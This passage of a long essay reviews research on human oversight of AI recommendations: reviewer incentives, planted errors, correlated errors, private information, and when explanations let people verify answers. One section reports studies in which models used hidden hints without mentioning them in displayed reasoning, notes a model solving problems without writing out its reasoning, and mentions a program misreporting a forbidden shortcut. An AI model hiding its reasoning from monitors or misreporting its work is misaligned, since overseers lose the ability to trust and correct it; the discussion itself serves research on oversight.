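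A simple example shows why. Suppose careful review costs a reviewer a dollar's worth of effort per case and catches 80% of errors, while approving without looking costs her nothing and catches none. Her employer cannot see which she does, so it pays her a bonus R for each right final answer. Review raises her chance of the bonus only when the machine is wrong, so it is worth her while only if

R × (1 − p) × 0.8 > $1.

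The bonus must exceed $6.25 if the machine is right 80% of the time, $25 if it is right 95% of the time, and $125 if it is right 99% of the time. The employer also has to pay it on almost every case, because almost every answer is right whether or not the person checks.

Yin, Su and Li prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). If pay rises by a fixed amount for each right answer and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − p). They also prove that no other scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem, although the minimum payment they derive for the general case grows much more slowly. Random spot checks do not help, because the machine got most of the sampled cases right.

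With the 99% machine, a reviewer must look carefully at 125 cases to catch one error, which takes $125 of effort under any contract. If the employer pays her $125 for each of those cases, each error caught costs about $15,600. The $125 of effort is due to the rarity of errors, while most of the $15,600 comes from paying for right answers when the employer wants attention.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the reviewer cares only about money and effort, her employer cannot observe her effort, and pay cannot fall below zero, which rules out fines. Real reviewers may also care about their patients or fear losing their licences. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone are not enough, but it gives no measurements. Employers can often observe some effort, as Uber could have by watching the video of its operators. The model also makes the optimistic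 assumption that reviewers never reject a right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction. Less effort can be the right choice, however. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the machine's ability accurately, a better machine always improves the joint result, because she can safely spend less time on each project and finish more of them. But she cuts her effort too much if she overestimates the machine, and over some range a better machine then makes the result worse. These findings are theoretical, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that the role of incentives in human–AI work remains largely unexplored.

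Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that review is cheaper when a machine is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know where to look. Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the machine's answers in a small share of cases, without telling the reviewer which ones, and pay a bonus for each error she corrects. In the example above, if 5% of cases contain a planted error, a bonus of just over $25 makes careful review worthwhile for the reviewer, however accurate the machine is. The bonuses cost the employer an average of a little over $1 per case.

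Planted errors also help an employer measure how well a reviewer checks. A machine that is right 99% of the time makes only about 50 mistakes in 5,000 cases, and nobody may know which cases those are. An employer can count how many planted errors a reviewer catches because it knows where they are. The count is a good guide only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the machine's own, and reviewers may look harder once they know they are being tested. A hospital would also have to keep any planted diagnosis that the reviewer missed from reaching the patient.

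## Why a check needs information the machine lacks

Bonuses and planted errors can make a reviewer look harder at each recommendation, but this does little good if she would make the same mistake as the machine. The argument that a checker has to differ from the machine in some way runs as follows:

1. A check catches an error only if the checker would not make the same error.
2. Partners who share all their data and reasoning tend to err together.
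3. So some independence must survive within a team if its members are to catch each other's errors.

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer answers the same questions and gets 30 wrong. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she is also wrong on 30% of the 20 questions it missed, which is 6, and she can catch the other 14. If she shares 80% of the machine's errors, she can catch only 4.

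| | Her errors are independent | She shares 80% of the machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors she can catch, out of 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Machine's right answers she would wrongly reject, out of 80 | 24 | 14 |
| Cases where she agrees with the machine, out of 100 | 62 | 82 |

She is right 70% of the time in both columns, so a test of her accuracy would not reveal the difference. The reviewer in the second column is close to being the redundant team member Lawless warns about, and her objections are a weaker sign that the machine is wrong. When she disagrees, the machine is wrong in 4 of 18 cases (22%), compared with 14 of 38 (37%) for the independent reviewer. Her employer might still prefer her because she agrees with the machine more often.

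Even the independent reviewer is wrong in most of her disagreements, so she still has to work out which of her objections are right.

Statisticians describe shared error with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when two partners' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err on the same cases. If the machine's error rate is m and the reviewer's is h, then

share of cases where both are wrong = m·h + ρ·√(m(1 − m)·h(1 − h)).

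In the example, this comes to 0.06 + 0.183ρ, so the second column corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use this formula to argue that above some critical correlation, no rule for combining two partners' answers and confidence can beat the better partner. The general idea is sensible, but their figure for the critical correlation is unreliable. For two partners of equal accuracy a, their main formula reduces to a²/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy this gives 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. Elsewhere they use 0.8 for the same case. They acknowledge that the formula is exact only when both partners do little better than chance.

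### How often people and machines err together

Language models are the clearest example of partners with similar training. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in different models' written answers, and cites earlier findings that the correlation rises as models become more capable. Correlated errors are a problem for the common practice of having one model check another.

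People also share errors with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software written and tested by AI, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that separate teams of programmers made correlated mistakes. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper still predicts that people will differ from machines more than machines differ from each other, because people learn in other ways and from other data. For example, doctored images that reliably fool image classifiers affect people much less, and only under severe time limits. But the paper says that the independence of a particular person from a particular machine should be measured, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it.

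In medicine, human and machine errors overlap partly because some cases are hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. It proposes that hospitals audit clinicians and AI on the same cases and count how often both are wrong. This count would be more useful than separate accuracy figures, but a hospital can make it only where it can establish the right diagnosis.

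An experiment in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles the worked example. In it, 144 people sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories such as "airplane" and "dog", first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The AI was wrong on 27% of the photographs, and the participants, working alone, were wrong on about 30%. According to the published averages, participants on their own were also wrong on about 76% of the photographs that the AI got wrong. They could therefore have corrected about a quarter of the AI's errors, but they corrected about 14%.

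A second group worked with an AI that Hemmer and colleagues had trained to do well on images that people find difficult. This AI was also wrong on 27% of the photographs, but participants shared only about 7% of its errors and corrected about 82% of them. The team error rate was 14.6%, compared with 24.7% in the first group.

This contrast is larger than one should expect in practice, because Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 photographs so that the two AIs would be equally accurate but make mistakes on different images. On the full test set, the complementary AI got 34% of images wrong and the ordinary one 27%. Participants who worked with the complementary AI also changed more correct suggestions into wrong answers.

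### Private information about a house

The participants in that experiment saw the same photographs as the AI, so they differed from it only in how they processed them. Hemmer and colleagues call this capability asymmetry. Their earlier preprint, *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), covers information asymmetry, a difference in what the partners know. This includes private information, which the person has and the AI lacks.

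Their 2025 article tests it with house prices. An AI estimated the price of each of 15 houses from the address, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The 101 participants had the same data, and about half of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Each participant made an estimate, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
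|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participant with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the team was not reliably better than the AI. With it, the team's average error was about $15,000 lower than the AI's, even though the participants on their own were much less accurate than the AI. A person can therefore improve on the estimates of a more accurate machine if she has information it lacks.

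However, participants used only part of this advantage. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much the team would gain if it always adopted the participant's estimate when that was closer to the true price than the machine's. Participants with the photograph achieved 45% of this gain, and those without it 34%.

### A hiring experiment with one hidden feature

Seeing a machine's reasoning could help people use more of their private information by showing them what the machine overlooked, or it could persuade them to set that information aside. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people, who played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 imaginary candidates.

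Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Chen and colleagues generated the right decisions from a formula,

log-odds of hiring = constant + 1.0 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × fit.

Fit therefore mattered most, with two extra points multiplying the odds of hiring by about 20. Participants did not see the formula and had to infer the pattern from ten past decisions. They saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates, and also saw fit for the next 20. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had the fit ratings, and participants knew this.

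For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct initial or final decision and got no feedback between rounds. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw a message that the AI was thinking, followed by the recommendation alone. The second saw one line of reasoning before the recommendation, and the third saw three lines.

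The AI's reasoning was sensible but incomplete. In one example, the AI rejects a candidate with little education and medium experience because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much more education. The argument contains no false statements, but it leaves out the rating that mattered most.

| | Bare recommendation | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
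| Agreement with the AI, fit hidden from everyone | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, fit shown to participants | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy when participants could see fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the AI and became much more accurate once they had information the AI lacked. But in the groups that saw reasoning, reliance fell less and accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement with the AI.

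The groups most likely differed because participants found the reasoning persuasive. The design rules out simple anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, because participants gave their own answers before they saw the AI's. All three groups then saw a recommendation, so the recommendation alone cannot explain the difference. Chen and colleagues had also told everyone that the AI lacked the fit rating, so ignorance of that gap cannot explain it either.

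The effects are small, though. Agreement rose by about four percentage points, which is less than one decision in 20. The accuracy gain fell by 2.0 points with brief reasoning and 3.2 with extensive reasoning, or about half a decision in 20, and this cost the average participant five cents at most. The result for brief reasoning is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Participants who saw reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of their private information.

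Part of the apparent loss may come from people doing better without the fit rating, because the gain is the difference between accuracy with and without it. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, which would reduce the later gain even if nobody neglected the fit rating. The increase in agreement when participants could see the fit rating is better evidence that reasoning swayed them. Counting how many of the AI's wrong recommendations each group overrode would have been more direct than either measure.

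A synthetic task also makes private information unusually easy to use. The participants' extra knowledge was a number on the same scale as the others, and they knew that the AI did not have it. A physician may have only a vague impression that a patient looks worse than yesterday, and may not know whether the program has taken this into account. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might resist the AI because they trust their own knowledge, or defer to it because its reasoning uses their professional vocabulary. Their participants also had no way to give the AI the missing rating and get a revised answer.

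A newer model would probably have the same basic problem, because reasoning about education and experience cannot recover a rating that is missing from the data. But its reasoning might be more persuasive.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied professionals with more realistic private information. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI never had the history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan.

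The patient's history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call the second mistake signal dependence neglect. Other researchers call a common form of it correlation neglect.

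An invented case shows how this can make an uncertain prediction harmful. Suppose 5% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate a probability of 30% for one of them. The AI sees the same shadow and also gives 30%. If it has noticed nothing else, her estimate should stay at 30%. But if she treats the prediction as new evidence, she reasons that a rise from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 8, and applies this to her own estimate:

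(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 8.1 ≈ 3.5, or a probability of about 78%.

She is now fairly sure of a diagnosis that neither her information nor the AI's made likely. Giving the AI's output only half its proper weight would reduce the error, but she would still be 55% confident in the diagnosis.

In the paper's model, a person who only underweights the AI always benefits from it on average, while one who neglects the overlap can do worse with it than without. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that extra information never harms a fully rational decision-maker but can harm one who misjudges the overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) derives a threshold for people who ignore it completely. If λ is the overlap and β is the weight a person gives the AI, a stronger AI can make her less accurate when

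λ > 1 − β/2.

This happens when the overlap exceeds one half at a weight of 1, or three quarters at a weight of 0.5. So the more people trust the AI, the less overlap it takes to put them at risk.

Agarwal and colleagues' radiology study judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. If all five missed the same faint sign, the study would count missing it as correct. It therefore cannot detect errors that radiologists share, which are the ones an independent machine would be most useful for catching.

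Private information can also make people overconfident. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that participants in a separate fact-checking experiment sometimes overrode an AI that was 95% sure. Agarwal and colleagues found that the participants did this mainly because they overestimated their own information, whereas the radiologists mostly underestimated the AI.

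### Training a machine to know something else

Moehring suggests teaching people to combine probabilities better, or training AI to focus on information people aren't already using. The complementary image classifier is an example of the second approach. An employer who adopts it may have to accept a machine that is less accurate on its own to get a better team.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two equally accurate AIs in a house-price task with 421 people. One AI used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, while the other used only features participants understood. The AI with the extra information reduced participants' errors only slightly more than the other, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0.

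They also tested an explanation that highlighted where the AI's prediction added to what people usually know. With the better-informed AI, this explanation reduced errors by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary feature scores and 6.0 for a recommendation alone. The improvement is modest, and the task was designed to produce one, but it suggests that an explanation can help by pointing out what is new to the reader.

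Such a machine may improve decisions without making them easier to check. If an AI relies on a pattern in the scan that no radiologist can see, its disagreement with a radiologist is informative, but she cannot inspect the pattern to find out which of them is wrong. To catch the AI's errors, she needs her own knowledge relevant to the diagnosis. Clinical history provides this now, but only because cost and privacy rules keep it out of the AI's training data. Giving the AI that history would probably improve it but leave the radiologist with less independent knowledge for checking it.

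### Moskowitz's model of a team decision

Lawless's co-author Ira Moskowitz seems to treat independence as a defect. His 2022 article *A Cost Metric for Team Efficiency*, in the collection edited by Lawless and colleagues, represents a team's progress as a point that moves along a line with some random wandering:

position at time t = Z + μt + σW(t).

Z is the starting point, μ is the team's skill, W(t) is random noise and σ is how much the team wanders. The team succeeds if it reaches A before 0. Moskowitz defines interdependence as the inverse of σ, so a team whose members act independently wanders a lot. His example is a skilled but uncoordinated kitchen crew that serves dessert before the main course.

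The probability of success depends on skill and wandering only through k = μ/σ²:

P(success) = (1 − e^(−2Zk)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ak)).

If A = 1 and Z = 0.6, a team with μ = 1 and σ = 1 succeeds 81% of the time, and halving σ raises this to 99%. But if μ is −1, so that the team tends towards the wrong answer, halving σ lowers its chance of success from 36% to 4%. Tighter coordination, meaning a smaller σ, makes a team more likely to reach whichever answer it tends towards. Moskowitz notes this reversal without applying it to checking, but it fits a team that has accepted a wrong recommendation, which can recover only through random movement away from that answer.

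The model has no separate members, so it cannot represent one of them correcting another. It also runs together independent action and independent judgment. If two people each make an estimate with error variance s², and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s²(1 + ρ) ÷ 2.

Averaging two equally variable judgments halves the variance if their errors are independent, but leaves it unchanged if they share the same errors. Independence therefore makes a combined judgment steadier, which is the opposite of its effect in Moskowitz's model. For example, a kitchen crew should coordinate when serving dishes, but a second cook should taste the soup before hearing the first cook's opinion.

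Moskowitz also proposes a measure of the cost of improving a team. Under this measure, cutting σ to a quarter of its starting value costs the same whether the team starts out chaotic or well coordinated. He chose it for its mathematical properties and did not estimate it from real teams, and he acknowledges that the model leaves out human psychology.

### Checking without private information

People often catch mistakes without knowing anything the machine doesn't. An editor can find a contradiction in a report, and a radiologist can look at the same scan as the program and see that it has mistaken a rib for a nodule. In the image experiment, participants corrected most of the complementary AI's errors by looking at the same photographs. This is consistent with the argument from independence, which requires only that the two partners' errors differ. They can differ because one partner has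 private information or because the two reason differently.

Reasoning cannot reveal every error, however. If a patient's chart lists the wrong medication, a physician and a program can both reason perfectly from it and reach the same wrong conclusion. To catch the error, one of them needs information from outside the chart, such as from the patient or the pharmacy. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about software. A reviewing model from a different company may make different mistakes from the model that wrote the code, but without a statement of what the program is supposed to do, it can only compare code with code. Petrov called the radar operators to try to get this kind of outside evidence.

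Discussion may also produce an answer that neither partner had at the start. Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude this from their impossibility result, which covers only rules for combining existing answers. For three of the 15 houses in the house-price experiment, the final estimates were on average more accurate than either the participants' first estimates or the AI's.

A person who checks a recommendation by reasoning has to do the reasoning herself. If she reads the machine's argument first and just follows it, she may repeat its mistake at a step she would have got right alone. The hiring experiment suggests that forming her own view first protects her only partly. She relies less on her own judgment when the screen shows evidence that settles the question.

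## When an explanation lets a person verify an answer

Some evidence settles a question as soon as a person sees it, while other evidence only makes an answer more believable. Fok and Weld think this difference explains why experiments on explanations have had such mixed results. Their argument has two premises:

1. An explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the machine's answer.
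2. Most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation comes with the answer.

Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely make a human–machine team perform better than either member alone. Their argument covers single decisions, and they accept that explanations can help engineers debug a model or help a user learn over time where a machine is weak.

### Mazes, birthplaces and film reviews

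Suppose a machine reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it shows nothing else, a person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 20 points has about 3.5 billion possible colourings, but checking one of them means looking at each connection only once.

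The maze drawing can confirm the machine's answer but can't disprove it. If the line crosses a wall, that route is bad, but the machine may have missed another one. The drawing can also become much less useful if the question changes slightly. If the machine has to name the nearest of three exits, a route to one exit isn't enough, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well if the machine drew the shortest route to each exit. Even then, people would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

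Highlighted text can let a person verify a machine's answer if that text is enough to establish the answer. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a machine answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the biography can check the answer from that sentence alone. In the other example, a machine classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The correct classification depends on the whole review, so the reader still has to read the rest.

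Feature scores usually don't let a person verify the answer either. At best they expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung. But the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to diagnose the patient from scratch. In other cases the machine gives a wrong answer for a credible reason, and the scores reveal no obvious flaw.

### How well the premises hold up

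Fok and Weld support the first premise with 29 comparisons from published experiments. They classified the explanation as enabling verification in five of them, and in all five the team did better than the person or the machine alone. The team did not do better than both in 21 of the other 24. It did in the remaining three, but it also did when people saw only the machine's answer and its confidence.

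This split is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known and give no procedure that others could use to classify new ones. The five successes also involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, and two of them used interactive explanations. A fairer test would have independent raters judge how verifiable each explanation is before anyone runs the experiment.

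The word "only" in the first premise may also be too strong. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists did better with reasoning than with a bare diagnosis, although a written rationale rarely proves a diagnosis. Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree. They expect that a line covering 90% of the route through a maze would still help, because it leaves little to work out. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since anyone can say that an explanation that helped must have allowed some verification.

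The second premise has less support. The 29 comparisons cover tasks that researchers chose to study, which may not represent the tasks people do at work. The premise is most plausible for predictions. Whether a borrower will default depends partly on future events, so a person cannot verify the prediction from anything on a screen. The premise is much less plausible for arithmetic or looking up a date.

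Psychologists who study groups similarly distinguish problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgment. Fok and Weld cite work by Laughlin and Ellis, who found that a group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it. This requires the members to share a language or a system of mathematics and have enough information. The one with the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show it, and the others must know enough to recognise that it is right. Verifiability therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation. For example, a photograph of pustules and a diagnostic criterion may be enough for a dermatologist to verify the type of rosacea, but not for her patient.

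### An answer that was hard to find and easy to check

Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in July 2026 that a famous conjecture in algebra was false. He had found a counterexample with the company's language model Fable 5.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. In that case, two different inputs would never give the same output.

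The mathematician Terence Tao set out the counterexample on his blog in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the three inputs, the three outputs are

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone who can multiply fractions can do half of the check. For the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y disappears, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

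F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. The other half of the check, showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere, takes a longer but routine calculation. Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification". He also thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map, because roughly 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, far more than one is free to choose. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, the day of the announcement.

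The map itself was enough to refute the conjecture, without any explanation of why it works. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation, and they try to supply part of one. They can explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao's post gives a geometric account of why the map works. These accounts help mathematicians understand the result.

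This case is unusually easy to check, however, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. If the conjecture had been true, no number of maps that satisfied it would have proved it, and mathematicians would have had to check a proof. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Verifiability and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports how the machine really reached its answer. Fok and Weld think faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. An explanation can have either property without the other:

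| | Lets the reader verify the answer | Does not let the reader verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The route that a maze program actually followed | The weights of a large linear model |
| Unfaithful | A correct proof that someone worked out after guessing the answer | An invented reason for predicting that a borrower will default |

The proof is unfaithful because it does not describe the guess, but it still shows that the answer is correct. The weights describe exactly how the model calculates, but nobody can use thousands of them to check whether a particular prediction is true.

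The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* puts more weight on faithfulness. It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent to people) and utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can create unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures. Fok and Weld are right about a reader who can check the answer itself, but the thesis has the better argument when she cannot. For example, a loan officer cannot verify a predicted default in advance, so she may have to judge the model by the factors it used, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead her about those factors.

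Researchers usually test faithfulness by interfering with the model. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's displayed reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after an important step is made wrong, the model probably did not depend on that step. Another method is to put a hint in the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that models often used such hints without mentioning them in their displayed reasoning.

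*Lie to Me* also cites evidence that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, though the evidence covers only one kind of hint. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect a problem by reading the reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits a key factor.

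Monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning may be getting harder. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a concern that more of a model's thinking will not appear in that reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore wants to monitor models' internal activity directly. This concern is also one reason the team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within about 18 months.

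Someone checking the Jacobian counterexample doesn't need a faithful account of how the model found the map, because the arithmetic is the same either way. Faithfulness matters when the question is what the machine did, such as whether a program that reports a finished task took a forbidden shortcut, because an unfaithful account is then a wrong answer.

### The cost of checking

An explanation that would let a person verify an answer is useless if she doesn't look at it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice and not as an unavoidable bias. A person can do the task herself, check the machine's answer or simply accept it, and she weighs the effort against the benefit of being right. Their account is verbal, but a simple version is that she checks when

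cost of checking < chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss from the error.

A bonus for right answers gives people more to gain from checking a machine's recommendation. An explanation can reduce the effort of checking, but it doesn't always. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

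Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, with 340 people, half saw only the suggestion and half also saw a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The route made no clear difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected a benefit in the middle size too, so the account did not correctly predict how hard a maze had to be for the route to help.

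Another experiment kept the route the same and changed only its format. Some people read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace through the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. Because the two formats contain the same information, this result strongly supports the idea that the effort of checking matters. It also suggests that a long written rationale may do little to help people check an answer, even when every sentence in it is true.

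Vasconcelos and colleagues then tried to make errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and a real system could rarely offer this kind of help, because a program that can detect that its route crosses a wall could reject the route automatically.

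In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance was also lower when solving a maze correctly paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. The highlighted route reduced overreliance here too. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results depend on explanations that reliably expose the machine's mistakes. The participants also practised with feedback beforehand, so they could learn that a line through a wall meant a wrong exit. The experiments show that people will use a check that is easy and conclusive, but not how often explanations from real systems provide one.

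### Two ways for a decision to be hard

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) seems to show the opposite. In this later experiment, explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard.

The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. Each participant saw 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. The researchers drew those five from a set of 14 errors, chosen so that most people working without the AI would have disagreed with its answer.

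Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) ÷ 0.8,

where a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, and 0.2 is the share one would expect if everyone guessed among the five professions. The 14 biographies ranged from 0.1, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

On the easiest biographies, people with highlights accepted the AI's wrong answer less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted wrong answers slightly more often. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Even on the easy biographies, people with highlights accepted the wrong profession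 more often than people who had no AI.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible because "hard" means different things in them. A large maze is hard because it takes a lot of work, but it has one clear solution, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. A biography is hard when it fits more than one profession, even though it takes no longer to read than an easy one. If the AI answers "surgeon" and highlights "patients" and "hospital", the highlighted words don't help a reader who is unsure whether the person is a surgeon or a physician. An explanation therefore helps when the right answer is laborious to find but easy to recognise, and much less when the reader would not recognise it.

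Many medical decisions are hard in the second way. A dermatologist who hesitates between two types of rosacea has usually looked at the whole photograph already, so highlighting part of it saves her little work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights may be more useful for supervising large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation. For harder decisions, they favour information from the field, such as medical literature, over explanations of how the model works.

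### Sources and contradictions

Language models often give an explanation and links to sources together, so it is hard to know which one affects the reader. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the two in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

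| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so some participants probably already believed Theta's wrong answers.

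People catch Theta's errors most often with sources alone. But if the percentages in the table stayed the same and Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, people would be more accurate overall with both sources and explanations. If Theta were right 90% of the time, for example, they would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone.

Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Even the people who clicked were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

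Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations did not. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. The result fits Fok and Weld's theory fairly well, because these explanations contained the evidence needed to reject the answer. But most people still accepted the answers, so giving people that evidence does not ensure that they use it.

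### Evidence in the same window

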